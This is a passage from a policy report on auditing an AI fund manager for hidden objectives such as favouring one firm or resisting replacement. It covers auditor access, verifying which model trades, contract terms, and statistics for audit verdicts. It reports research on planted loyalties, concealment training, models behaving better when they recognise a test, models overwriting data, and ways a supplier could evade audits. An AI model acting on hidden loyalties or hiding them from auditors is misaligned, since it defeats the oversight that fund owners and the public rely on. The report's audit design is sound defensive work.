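| News of a successor | Unrestricted querying of two copies | A market simulator; a statistician | Yes |
| Interviewing the model | Unrestricted querying | Little computing; an experienced auditor or an AI agent | Yes |
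| Prefilling | Control over how the reply begins | As for interviews | No |
| Reading the model's reasoning | The original written reasoning | A second language model as monitor | Only if the logs include it |
| Searching the training data | Training data | A language model to screen documents | No |
| Probe for deception or favouritism | Activations, and weights if auditors train copies | Up to dozens of trained copies; specialists | No |
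| Gradient attribution | Gradients | Moderate computing; a specialist | No |
| Sparse autoencoder or activation oracle | Activations, and weights to train an oracle | Days on advanced chips; specialists | No |
| Suppressing a feature | The ability to change activations | Thousands of altered runs; a specialist | No |
| Comparing the model with an earlier version | Activations or weights of both versions | Moderate computing; a specialist | Only their behaviour, if both still run |

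With only logs and queries, auditors can still run the tests that measure what the manager does. They could report that it buys the transformer maker's shares five percentage points more often than a competitor's, or that it locks up more money after reading about a successor. They could also rule out some causes by cleaning the prompts and the data. If the tilt remained, they would struggle to find out why, and they could easily miss a loyalty with an unusual trigger, as the black-box audits by Lamerton and Roger did.

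The log should record every company the manager looked at, the documents it read, the scores it gave and the orders it decided against, as well as its trades, because a manager can favour a firm by never considering its competitors. The log would also let auditors take their test files from real takeover bids and share issues instead of inventing them.

A supplier's limits on querying would matter more than the price. A matched-name test of a single suspect takes about 3,100 runs, which would cost $310 if each run costs ten cents. At that price, the two-round search of 1,000 firms would cost about $130,000. But if the supplier limited its customers to a few thousand runs a day, that search would take a year or more.

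Restricting access can also increase the labour an audit requires. In the game with the chocolate recipes, Anthropic recorded 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours for the three winning teams, while the team without access to the training data worked for more than 70 without success.

A contract should name each item of access, because the usual labels have no settled meaning. In *AI Forensics*, an investigator with grey-box access has the logs and prompts but none of the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the same term for partial access to the internals, and puts logs, training data and source code under "outside-the-box" access. A fund that bought "grey-box access" could get either. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines three levels that combine access to the model with information about it. It suggests that the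 lowest level, black-box access with minimal information, may suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. A hidden favour to one firm would pose almost no systemic risk, so a supplier could follow that advice and still give the fund's auditors too little access.

### Whether the examined model is the one that trades

An audit is useful only if the model the auditors examine is the one that places the orders. When the fund runs the model on its own machines, the auditors can check this with a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string that changes if any weight changes. They record the hash of the model they examined and compare it with the hash of the one in use.

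When a model runs on the supplier's machines, auditors can't see its file, so researchers have looked for ways to identify a model from its answers. *KBF* (2026) describes a method that uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, chosen because the genuine model answers them consistently. The auditor puts the same questions to the developer's official service and to the suspect service. In simulations, the method detected substitution 95 per cent of the time even when a cheaper model answered only 15 per cent of requests.

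*API-TAIL* (2026) needs only the text of the answers and the weights of the advertised model. The auditor runs that model locally and calculates how likely it would have been to produce each word of the answers. An honest supplier may run the model with different settings, so the auditor has to compare the answers with a range of legitimate configurations. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) covers services that reveal only summaries of the model's reasoning. It warns that related models can differ so little that a supplier could hide the difference by editing the output.

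*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software method works reliably against a determined supplier. The strongest method compares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, but many services don't reveal them. A trusted execution environment, which is a sealed part of a processor, gives a better guarantee. It can sign a statement of which code and weights it has loaded, which the auditor checks against the approved hashes. This requires suitable hardware, a supplier willing to offer the service, and a trustworthy way to distribute the hashes.

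Most of this research concerns suppliers that substitute a cheaper model at random to save money. Someone who wanted to help the transformer maker might instead use the altered model only for that firm's files, or for everyone except the auditors, and trivia questions would then always reach the genuine model. Auditors should therefore check the manager's real answers from the logs. The method in *API-TAIL* might work for this because it operates on existing text, although nobody appears to have tried it on a fund's records.

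If auditors draw 300 orders at random, rebuild each from its stored inputs and find that all 300 match, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the orders came from some other system. But if the altered model handled only the transformer maker's files, and these produced one order in 1,000, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about three times in four. The auditors should therefore also rebuild every order in the suspected company's shares. A language model's output is partly random, so even an answer that came from the approved model may not match exactly when rebuilt, unless the log includes the random numbers used. Without those numbers, the auditors have to judge whether the approved model could plausibly have produced the logged answer.

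An auditor who checks only the language model's hash will miss a changed prompt or a loosened limit on single holdings in the optimiser. The fund needs a manifest, a list of hashes that covers the language model, the forecasting models, the prompts, the optimiser's code and limits, and the software that runs the models. The list includes the software because a hash of the weights would miss the single-neuron tampering described earlier. For each order, the fund should record the manifest in force and the exact documents the data feeds delivered.

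The manager and its supplier shouldn't be able to alter these records. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, models overwrote raw data, which is a reason to send the logs to storage that accepts new entries but no changes. General government standards may not require enough. The Australian government's *Summary table requirements* for AI systems requires agencies to plan how they will archive and destroy data, but only recommends that they map the data supply chain and make it traceable. Traceability should be compulsory for a fund, because a doctored data feed can produce the favouritism on its own.

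### Objections to letting auditors in

A supplier's most serious objection is that someone might steal the weights, which may have cost billions of dollars to produce. Every copy in an audit office is another target for thieves. But most white-box tests don't need a copy outside the supplier's premises, because auditors can run the tests there and take away only the results. A model with 70 billion weights occupies about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Attribution scores for 10,000 files, with 1,000 scores per file, occupy about 40 megabytes, which is 3,500 times less. A strict limit on outgoing data would therefore let auditors export the scores but not the weights. Even tests that require auditors to train new copies of the model could run on the supplier's machines.

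Suppliers also want to protect trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, information that developers consider crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risks, which has led to disputes and redactions. State audit offices already handle defence contracts and tax files, so they have some experience of reporting a conclusion without publishing all the evidence. A fund's auditors would also have less reason to ask for the most valuable secrets. To test whether an owner's name affects a score, they need to run the model and measure its gradients, but not to know how the supplier gathered its data or designed the training.

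Sending queries to the supplier can reveal the fund's secrets. If the auditors send it 3,000 files about the transformer maker, the supplier learns which firm they suspect, and perhaps what the fund is about to buy. The supplier's staff could trade on that information or adjust the model before the next test. To reveal less, auditors could use old files, mix in files about other firms and spread the queries over ordinary working days. They could also ask the supplier to stop recording their queries. The European Commission's draft rules of March 2026 on evaluating AI models included a power to make developers disable logging that could track an evaluation. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supports that power because a developer that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them.

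Taxpayers might object that the supplier could capture its auditors. For example, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic has chosen the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators placed inside a developer shouldn't have other significant business with it.

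The audit office can fix this by choosing and paying the examiners itself, but few people are qualified and many of them have worked for developers. Uuk criticises the Commission's draft for considering only the previous 12 months of formal ties, when the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked in the industry in the past three years. He still proposes letting people move straight from developers into evaluation until August 2028, so that the profession can grow. He would bar them from taking jobs with developers for 12 months after an appointment. A fund's audit office could copy that rule, and it should also ask examiners to declare any interest in the firms the fund invests in.

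Auditors can also become dependent on a supplier through their tools. An audit office that used the supplier's model to read the manager's records might inherit that model's biases, including any in favour of its developer. It would be safer to use a model from another company, or to compare the findings of two models.

### Examining a model where it is kept

One way outside examiners have studied closed models is by visiting the developer and using its machines. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI let three researchers investigate on site, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers had two days at first, and two further invitations brought the total to six days. There was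 so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. A fund's auditors could face the same problem if they had to review years of decisions in a short visit, so they should choose their files and write their tests before they arrive.

Supervised remote queries let an auditor test a model without travelling. The auditor writes a program, the model's owner checks it and runs it on the real system, and only the agreed result comes back. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* presents infrastructure for such audits and demonstrates it on a log of an AI system's users, leaving the model and its training data for later. The approach should suit gradient attribution, since the auditor can specify the calculation in advance. It is less suitable for open-ended investigation, where the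 auditor chooses each query after seeing the last result and needs the owner's approval every time. The owner could also return false results, which auditors could guard against by including files for which they already know the answer or by requiring signed hardware.

Developers have also begun to place evaluators inside their companies for longer periods. Reuters reports that six METR employees now have office space and company computers at Anthropic, with internal access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

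OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week stay at OpenAI, starting in early December, to review how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. The evaluators will see the original reasoning of a handful of models and many records of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment. It cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI declined and send the unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A public auditor could likewise publish a short report and give the legislature the full one in confidence.

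The nearest precedent for an outside interpretability audit is the work of Goodfire, which develops tools for reading models' internals. Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Evaluators who spend a long time inside a developer can find things that a test of the finished model misses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. If a supplier's employee planted a loyalty during training, the best evidence might be a record of who added which documents to the training data. But the evaluators now inside developers study other dangers, and nobody has asked them to check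 whether a model prefers one transformer maker to another. Several public funds that use the same supplier could share the cost of an evaluator to check for such preferences.

### What an audit office can demand

State audit offices have legal rights to the records of the bodies they audit, which should cover most of what a fund holds. Britain's National Audit Act 1983, for example, gives the head of the National Audit Office access to documents in the custody or under the control of the body under examination. The fund's logs, prompts and optimiser settings would qualify. The weights of a rented model probably wouldn't, since they belong to the supplier and stay on its machines. The law varies between countries, and some audit offices can also inspect contractors' records. Even then, a right to read documents may not include a right to run experiments, and auditors who received the weights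 would need machines to run them before they could learn anything. The fund's contract with the supplier can provide the necessary access if it gives the fund the right to test the model and to pass that right on to its auditors.

The audit offices' own guidance covers method and creates no new powers. The offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint white paper because public auditors had little guidance on auditing machine learning, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. In *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Germany's Bundesrechnungshof describes it as the first internationally agreed paper of its kind. The paper draws on the offices' experience with ordinary software projects and pilot audits of machine learning in public administration, and includes a catalogue for auditors to work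 through. The Dutch audit office also has its own framework. INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* links it to a public debate that intensified after a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a government fraud-detection system.

A fund's auditors could use this guidance to examine the forecasting models, the data and the optimiser, but would probably have to add the tests for hidden objectives themselves. They would also have few colleagues to learn from. Britain's National Audit Office says in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it has not come across many examples of machine learning in government decisions.

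### What AI laws and promises add

The European Union has the most extensive powers to examine general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The rules for using these powers took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules, as published on EUR-Lex, let the Commission demand whatever access suits the purpose of an evaluation, which may include source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission sets the time limit and technical conditions, and a developer that refuses can face a fine.

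Only the Commission's AI Office and the independent experts the Commission appoints have these powers, so a fund's audit office can't use them. *Article 92* also limits evaluations to two grounds. The AI Office may check whether a developer is meeting its legal obligations if the information already requested is insufficient, or it may investigate systemic risks to the Union as a whole. A slight preference for one company's shares would be hard to fit under either ground. The powers also concern the model itself, but the fault could lie in the fund's prompts or optimiser.

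The AI Act allows businesses that build systems on a general-purpose model to lodge a complaint about its developer. A fund that had built its own manager on such a model might qualify, and might benefit indirectly from complaining. Uuk warns that complainants often depend on the developer, which could retaliate with higher prices or worse service, and that the draft rules did not explicitly keep complainants' identities confidential. The draft also did not mention publishing evaluation results. If the final rules are the same, the Commission could examine the model a fund uses without the fund learning what it found.

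Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 are two relevant US state measures on outside assessment. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency. The register could help a fund find an auditor, but wouldn't give that auditor access to any model. Before relying on either measure, a fund should check whether it covers harms smaller than a catastrophe, and whether it lets the state's own auditor read the full assessment rather than only a published summary. If it does neither, the state's auditor gains no more from it than any other member of the public.

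Developers have promised more access than these laws demand, but to evaluators of their own choosing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links the company's work with METR to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators need its permission to publish only at the lowest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors and sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

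Auditors can get less access than a company promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that outside researchers would get employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's voluntary action, but doesn't think the company has kept its pledge.

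None of these arrangements gives a customer's auditor a right to access, but they are useful in negotiations because they show that developers can provide deep access when they want to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' original reasoning. A supplier that had agreed to this couldn't easily tell a fund that it was impossible to show the reasoning to outsiders.

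### Renting, downloading or building the model

Because the law gives auditors so little hold over a supplier, the fund's choice of model largely determines which tests they can run.

| | Rented closed model | Open-weight model | Model built by the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and gradients | Only with the supplier's consent | Yes | Yes |
| Control over how the reply begins | If the service allows it | Yes | Yes |
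| Original reasoning | Sometimes only a summary | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Held by the supplier | Usually only what the fund added | Yes, if archived |
| Earlier versions | At the supplier's discretion | Published releases and the fund's own copies | Yes, if archived |
| Proof of identity | Signed hardware statements or statistical tests | Hash | Hash |
| Reach of a right to the fund's records | Stops at the supplier | Covers the fund's copy | Covers everything |

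An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, allows nearly every test in this audit, but not a full search of the training data. Researchers developed many of the audit tools on such models, including Llama and Qwen, so auditors can reuse some of their work. The fund would need its own computers and specialists, and might have to accept a less capable model. It would have less recourse if something went wrong, because a developer that gives a model away usually promises little about it. The fund should download the weights from the original developer and check the hash, since anyone can add a hidden loyalty to an open model and publish it under a similar name.

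Auditors get the most access when a fund builds its own model from scratch, but few funds could afford to do so. The supplier could no longer plant a hidden objective, but the fund's own staff still could, because they would control the training, the prompts and the records. The audit office would therefore need to keep its own copy of the hashes and the training data from the start.

A fund is more likely to download an open model and train it further on financial documents. This helps an audit because the original release serves as an earlier version. If the trained model favours the transformer maker and the original doesn't, the loyalty probably came from the fund's own training, and the auditors can search all the documents used. If both versions favour the maker, the cause probably lies with the original developer, whose training data the auditors may never see.

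### Terms to agree before buying

A fund has the most bargaining power before it signs. Once the manager has filled a portfolio with assets that only its models can value, a threat to leave is less credible. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026), which covers AI, algorithmic and autonomous systems, tells buyers to attend to monitoring, due diligence and whether the contract is sufficient. For an audit of hidden objectives, a sufficient contract would include at least these terms:

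- The audit office, and any experts it appoints, may use every right of access the fund has. The supplier may object to an expert only on stated grounds of security or conflict of interest, and an outside arbiter decides.
- Auditors may run as many queries as they need at a fixed price, including queries that set the opening of the model's reply. The supplier doesn't inspect those queries or train on them.
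- The fund receives the original reasoning for every decision, not a summary, and stores it with the inputs, scores and orders.
- The supplier computes activations and gradients on files the auditors choose, lets them suppress features, and does so on its own premises if it won't release the weights.
- Auditors may search the data from the later stages of training, in which a planted loyalty is most likely to leave recognisable documents. For the vast body of earlier text, the supplier runs the auditors' searches and returns the matching passages.
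- The supplier gives notice of every change to the model, keeps each version the fund has used for several years, and lets auditors run the old and new versions on the same files.
- Each answer comes with proof of which model produced it, preferably a signed statement from the hardware.
- The supplier discloses its main shareholders, investors and business partners, and updates the list. Auditors need it to choose suspects for the matched-name tests.
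- Auditors may publish their conclusions without the supplier's consent. It may request redactions of defined trade secrets within a fixed period, and the auditors may report that it did so.
- The fund may suspend the manager at any time without penalty, and the supplier must help to hand over the records to a successor.

A supplier may accept the terms on logs, queries and old versions but refuse those on the model's internals. The fund could still use the model if it limited the damage a hidden favour could do. In the earlier example, the manager of a $100 billion fund put an extra $500 million into the transformer maker. If the fund's own optimiser capped every holding at 0.1 percentage points above its benchmark weight, the manager could exceed that weight by at most $100 million in any one firm's shares. The cap would also limit investments the manager had good reason to make, so the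 fund would give up some possible return because it couldn't inspect the model.

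## What an audit result would justify saying about a real fund manager

Auditors with access can run the tests, but they still have to decide how much to trust the results. Almost all the evidence on how well the tests work comes from test models, so an auditor's conclusions depend on whether that evidence also applies to a real manager, whose hidden objective, if it has one, the auditors did not plant.

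### How the training of a test model changes the result

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small language models to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained each habit in seven ways, adjusting the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Then they tried to identify the habits with activation oracles, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and steering. Each tool's success usually varied widely across the seven versions of a habit, so the strength of the habit alone did not determine how easy it was to find. The training method that made one habit easy to find often made another hard to find.

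One of the seven methods more closely resembled how developers train their models. The researchers repeated a stage of a public model's original training, in which the model learns to prefer some answers to others, and altered part of the data to fit the habit. Activation oracles and steering usually did worse on these models than on most others. Habits were also harder to find in a new model that had learned them by imitating a test model's answers. Oracles identified the habit in 16.3 per cent of cases for these imitators, against an average of 41.1 per cent for the models trained in the seven ways. An insider could use imitation to hide a loyalty. Developers also train models on other models' answers for ordinary reasons, so a loyalty might spread without anyone intending it.

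In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) investigated why such results vary. They re-examined 80 of the car-buying models from Pando, the study in which gradient methods helped auditors and most other tools didn't. Learning the hidden rule had damaged these models. Their conversation scored 86 per cent as high as the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's.

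The researchers retrained each model to follow the same rule with less damage, then tried the tools again. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. After allowing for the complexity of the rules, changes in four measures of damage explained 25 per cent of the variation in how much the lens improved. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain Pando's poor result for the logit lens. The evidence is only a correlation, and none of the four measures correlated reliably with the improvement on its own.

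Wang and colleagues also trained models with medical biases, which resemble favouritism because an irrelevant detail changes the decision. Some of the models chose lower doses for Asian patients. For this bias, the Jacobian lens showed more relevant words in models that had kept more of their medical ability, but for a bias about women, it showed fewer relevant words in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. More realistic test models can therefore be easier or harder to audit, so auditors can't correct for the difference in realism by adjusting a published success rate up or down.

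The organisers of an auditing game for fund managers could reduce the problem by also planting objectives through imitation and through changes to an ordinary stage of training. If auditors found the favouritism however it was planted, they would have better reason to expect to find it in a real case.

### Why a real manager may be easier or harder to audit

A real manager would probably be more capable than most test models and would not be damaged in the way they were, which could make its internals easier to read. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the models with harmless habits, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. A working manager also leaves far more evidence than a test model. It may have written thousands of analyses, some of which could reveal the objective. Among the medical models, auditors without white-box tools did much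 better when a model's written reasoning often mentioned its bias.

A real fund manager's hidden objective may have developed gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internals, which may make their test models unrealistically easy to audit. Szablewski and colleagues expect that the earlier in training a model acquires a habit, the harder the habit will be to detect. A manager that learned to please its risk committee over years of rewarded decisions might have no distinct internal feature for doing so.

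The objective may also lie outside the language model. Most of the audit tools translate activations into words, which helps little with a forecasting model that processes only prices. Favouritism could also come from how the parts interact. A language model might score the transformer maker a little too high, and an optimiser that reacts strongly to small differences might turn that into a large holding. Auditors who examined each part separately could find both acceptable.

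A third difficulty is that the manager may know more about investing than its auditors. It could justify a purchase with reasons the auditors can't refute, whether or not those reasons led to the purchase.

Test models are probably a fair guide to a loyalty that an insider planted with a small batch of training examples. Published success rates are more likely to be too optimistic for an objective that grew out of ordinary training, and a fund won't know in advance which kind it faces.

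### Managers that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to read records of AI systems at work and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. The study measured whether models could recognise tests when asked, not whether they would consider the possibility of a test unprompted or change their behaviour.

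Some models change their behaviour when told that a task is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, using a task that tempts a model to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and its author calls the results very tentative.

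Anthropic has looked for the same effect in the internals of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of audit conversations, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

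The effect can go in either direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they guessed correctly, but only 22.8 per cent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the tests matched the real cases only approximately.

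A fund manager could make a similar mistake in the test for entrenchment. If it thought the board minutes about a successor were a planted trick, it might ignore them. The two copies would then behave alike, and the auditors would wrongly conclude that news of a successor made no difference.

More realistic test software would not always help, because the task itself can seem suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates the effect of the task from that of the software by running tasks that institute staff had really given a coding agent in test software. It warns that some high-stakes tasks may inevitably make models suspicious, because nobody yet gives models such tasks in real use. Minutes that announce the manager's replacement may look suspicious in any software.

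Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argues that auditors shouldn't expect to catch a model that knows about the audit and can conceal its aims strategically. It suggests measuring how well models can evade audits, and using the result to decide how much to trust an audit that finds nothing. A fund could do this by telling a copy of its manager to favour a harmless invented company and hide that it was doing so. If auditors who hadn't been told which company it was couldn't identify it, a clean audit of the real manager would be weak evidence that it has no hidden objective.

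### Replaying real decisions

Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations and replaced the last answer with one written by a newer model. They found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 per cent of runs from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. For these replayed conversations, the share classified as tests and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

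Replays also predicted what models would do after release. For types of misconduct whose frequency changed substantially, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. The researchers expected GPT-5.4 to use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service.

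A fund can replay its own decisions if its logs hold every document, price and prompt the manager received. Auditors would restore these inputs as they stood on the day, rerun the decision, and then repeat it with one detail changed, such as the firm's name. They should choose decisions made after the model's training ended, since its training data might otherwise include how the investment turned out. They should also use logs from the same manager, because Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a conversation affected how real it looked to other models. Regenerating the last few messages didn't remove the effect.

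Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. A manager that searches for news during a replay has to receive what it would have found on the original day. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the tools in coding work. At first, another model trying to pick out the real version chose the imitation only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitator could consult the original records, the code as it stood then, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Archived market data should make this easier for a fund, although the simulator would still have to invent the market's reaction to a large order.

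Replays cover only the situations that auditors sample. If a trigger condition occurs once in 10,000 decisions, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of including it. Auditors should therefore add real takeover bids and share issues to the random sample.

### The arithmetic of a verdict

The formula for flagged memos, rD / [rD + (1 − r)F], also gives the probability that a manager has a hidden objective after a positive audit. Here r is the probability before the audit, D the chance that the audit detects an objective that exists, and F the chance that it reports one that doesn't. After a clean audit, the probability becomes

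r(1 − D) / [r(1 − D) + (1 − r)(1 − F)]

Suppose r is 5 per cent, D is 50 per cent and F is 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 managers, 50 would have a hidden objective, and the audit would detect 25 of them. It would also wrongly flag 95 of the 950 honest managers. Of the 880 managers with a clean result, 25 (2.8 per cent) would have a hidden objective. Of the 120 with a positive result, 25 (21 per cent) would have one.

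| Probability before the audit | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | After a clean audit | After a positive audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 5% | 22% | 10% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 2.6% | 72% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 12% | 56% |

With a detection rate of 22 per cent, a clean audit hardly changes the probability that the manager has a hidden objective. A lower false-alarm rate makes a positive result much more convincing but has almost no effect on what a clean one shows. Auditors would need a detection rate of about 83 per cent for a clean audit to reduce the probability from 5 per cent to below 1 per cent.

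The 5 per cent and the 10 per cent are assumptions, because nobody knows how many AI fund managers have hidden objectives or has measured how often an audit would flag an honest one. The 22 per cent is the average success rate on the hardest group of models in AuditBench, but it is not a measured detection rate for fund managers. Those models were chatbots, all had a planted behaviour, and the auditor succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

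Auditors could let readers choose the initial probability that a manager has a hidden objective. If auditors published the detection and false-alarm rates from an auditing game on similar managers, a legislator could start from 5 per cent or 20 per cent and calculate the probability of a hidden objective given the audit result.

### When two tests count as two

A positive result multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by D/F, which is 5 in the first example. The odds rise from 1:19 to 5:19, which is the 21 per cent in the table. If a second, independent test with the same error rates is also positive, the odds rise to 25:19, or 57 per cent. Two clean results from such tests would lower the probability to 1.6 per cent.

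Two tests are independent in this sense if an error by one doesn't make the same error by the other more likely. This must hold for false alarms among honest managers and for misses among managers with a hidden objective.

Many pairs of tests would not meet this condition. Matched-name tests and gradient attribution might use the same files, and if those files left out a competitor's recent scandal, both tests could wrongly indicate favouritism toward the transformer maker. Suppose the second test repeats 60 per cent of the first one's false alarms and confirms 80 per cent of its correct detections. Then a second positive result multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.6, and the probability rises from 21 per cent to 26 per cent rather than to 57 per cent.

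Interviews, balanced files and the news of a successor can all fail together if the manager recognises that it is being tested. A search of the training data doesn't have that weakness, because the manager takes no part in it. A comparison of the manager's past trades with another manager's also avoids it, provided the manager being audited didn't expect anyone to examine its trades. Auditors would therefore learn more by adding one of these two checks than by writing another set of interview questions.

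Repeating a test reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that every run shares. Wang and colleagues ran the same gradient-based audit five times on one car-buying model, whose rule depended on fuel economy, interior and horsepower. The auditor wrote five different rules, with accuracy ranging from 47 to 87 per cent, and none was fully correct. The auditor was right all five times on a model with a simpler rule.

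False alarms add up across tests, as they do across firms. An honest manager given ten independent tests, each with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, has a 65 per cent chance of failing at least one. Auditors need to decide before they start how many positive results, and in which tests, would support a finding.

### Training a manager until it passes

If a manager fails a test, the supplier may offer to retrain it until it passes. The retrained manager could pass because the training removed the favouritism, or because it taught the manager to behave well on that kind of test. Once the supplier has trained every manager until it passes, the result no longer distinguishes honest managers from dishonest ones.

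Suppose that after a positive audit, the probability that a manager has a hidden objective is 21 per cent. If retraining would remove the objective from half of the managers that have one and teach the other half to evade the test, the probability would still be about 10 per cent after the manager passed a repeat test, twice the auditors' initial estimate of 5 per cent.

The concealment training in AuditBench shows how this can happen. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated attacker to find questions that drew out confessions, had another model rewrite the answers to remove the confessions, and trained the test models on the rewritten answers. Afterwards the test models rarely confessed, even when asked new questions, but they still had their planted behaviours. So holding back some questions of the same type would not have protected the test. The researchers deliberately preserved the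 behaviours by including examples of them in the training. A supplier trying to fix a manager wouldn't do that, so ordinary retraining might remove more of the planted behaviour.

Training on known failures can help. OpenAI built tests from incidents involving a model that worked on long tasks, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. The evidence that the training had worked came from outside the tests, and a fund could follow the same principle. It could let the supplier train on one set of failures, then judge the new version by tests of a different kind, which the supplier never sees. If the supplier retrained the manager on matched names, for instance, the auditors could check its bond purchases, votes and replayed decisions.

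A fund can make a test unreliable without training the manager to pass it. If the fund tries one version after another and keeps the first that passes, that version may have a hidden objective that the test missed. The auditors should report how many versions they tested.

### Wording an auditor could sign

The grades proposed below describe what the manager does and what causes that behavior, so auditors don't have to prove that the manager wants anything.

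| Opinion | Proof it needs | Response it warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Unable to form an opinion | The auditors could not confirm which model was trading, or could not run the main tests | Keep strict limits on the manager until the auditors get access |
| No evidence of a hidden objective found by these methods | All planned tests completed, with the smallest detectable favour and the conditions tried | Keep the ordinary limits and repeat the audit when the manager changes |
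| Unexplained difference in treatment | A difference of known size that appears again on new files | Limit holdings in the affected firms and look for the cause |
| Evidence points to a hidden objective | The difference survives clean prompts, fuller information and comparison with similar firms, and an independent kind of test agrees | Stop the manager's purchases in those firms, preserve all records and prepare a replacement |
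| Hidden objective demonstrated | The suspected objective correctly predicts new decisions, the auditors have traced its cause in the model or its training, and a second team has reproduced the findings | Remove the manager, review its past trades and find out who or what was responsible |

Each opinion should come with its limits. For a clean result on favouritism, an auditor might sign this:

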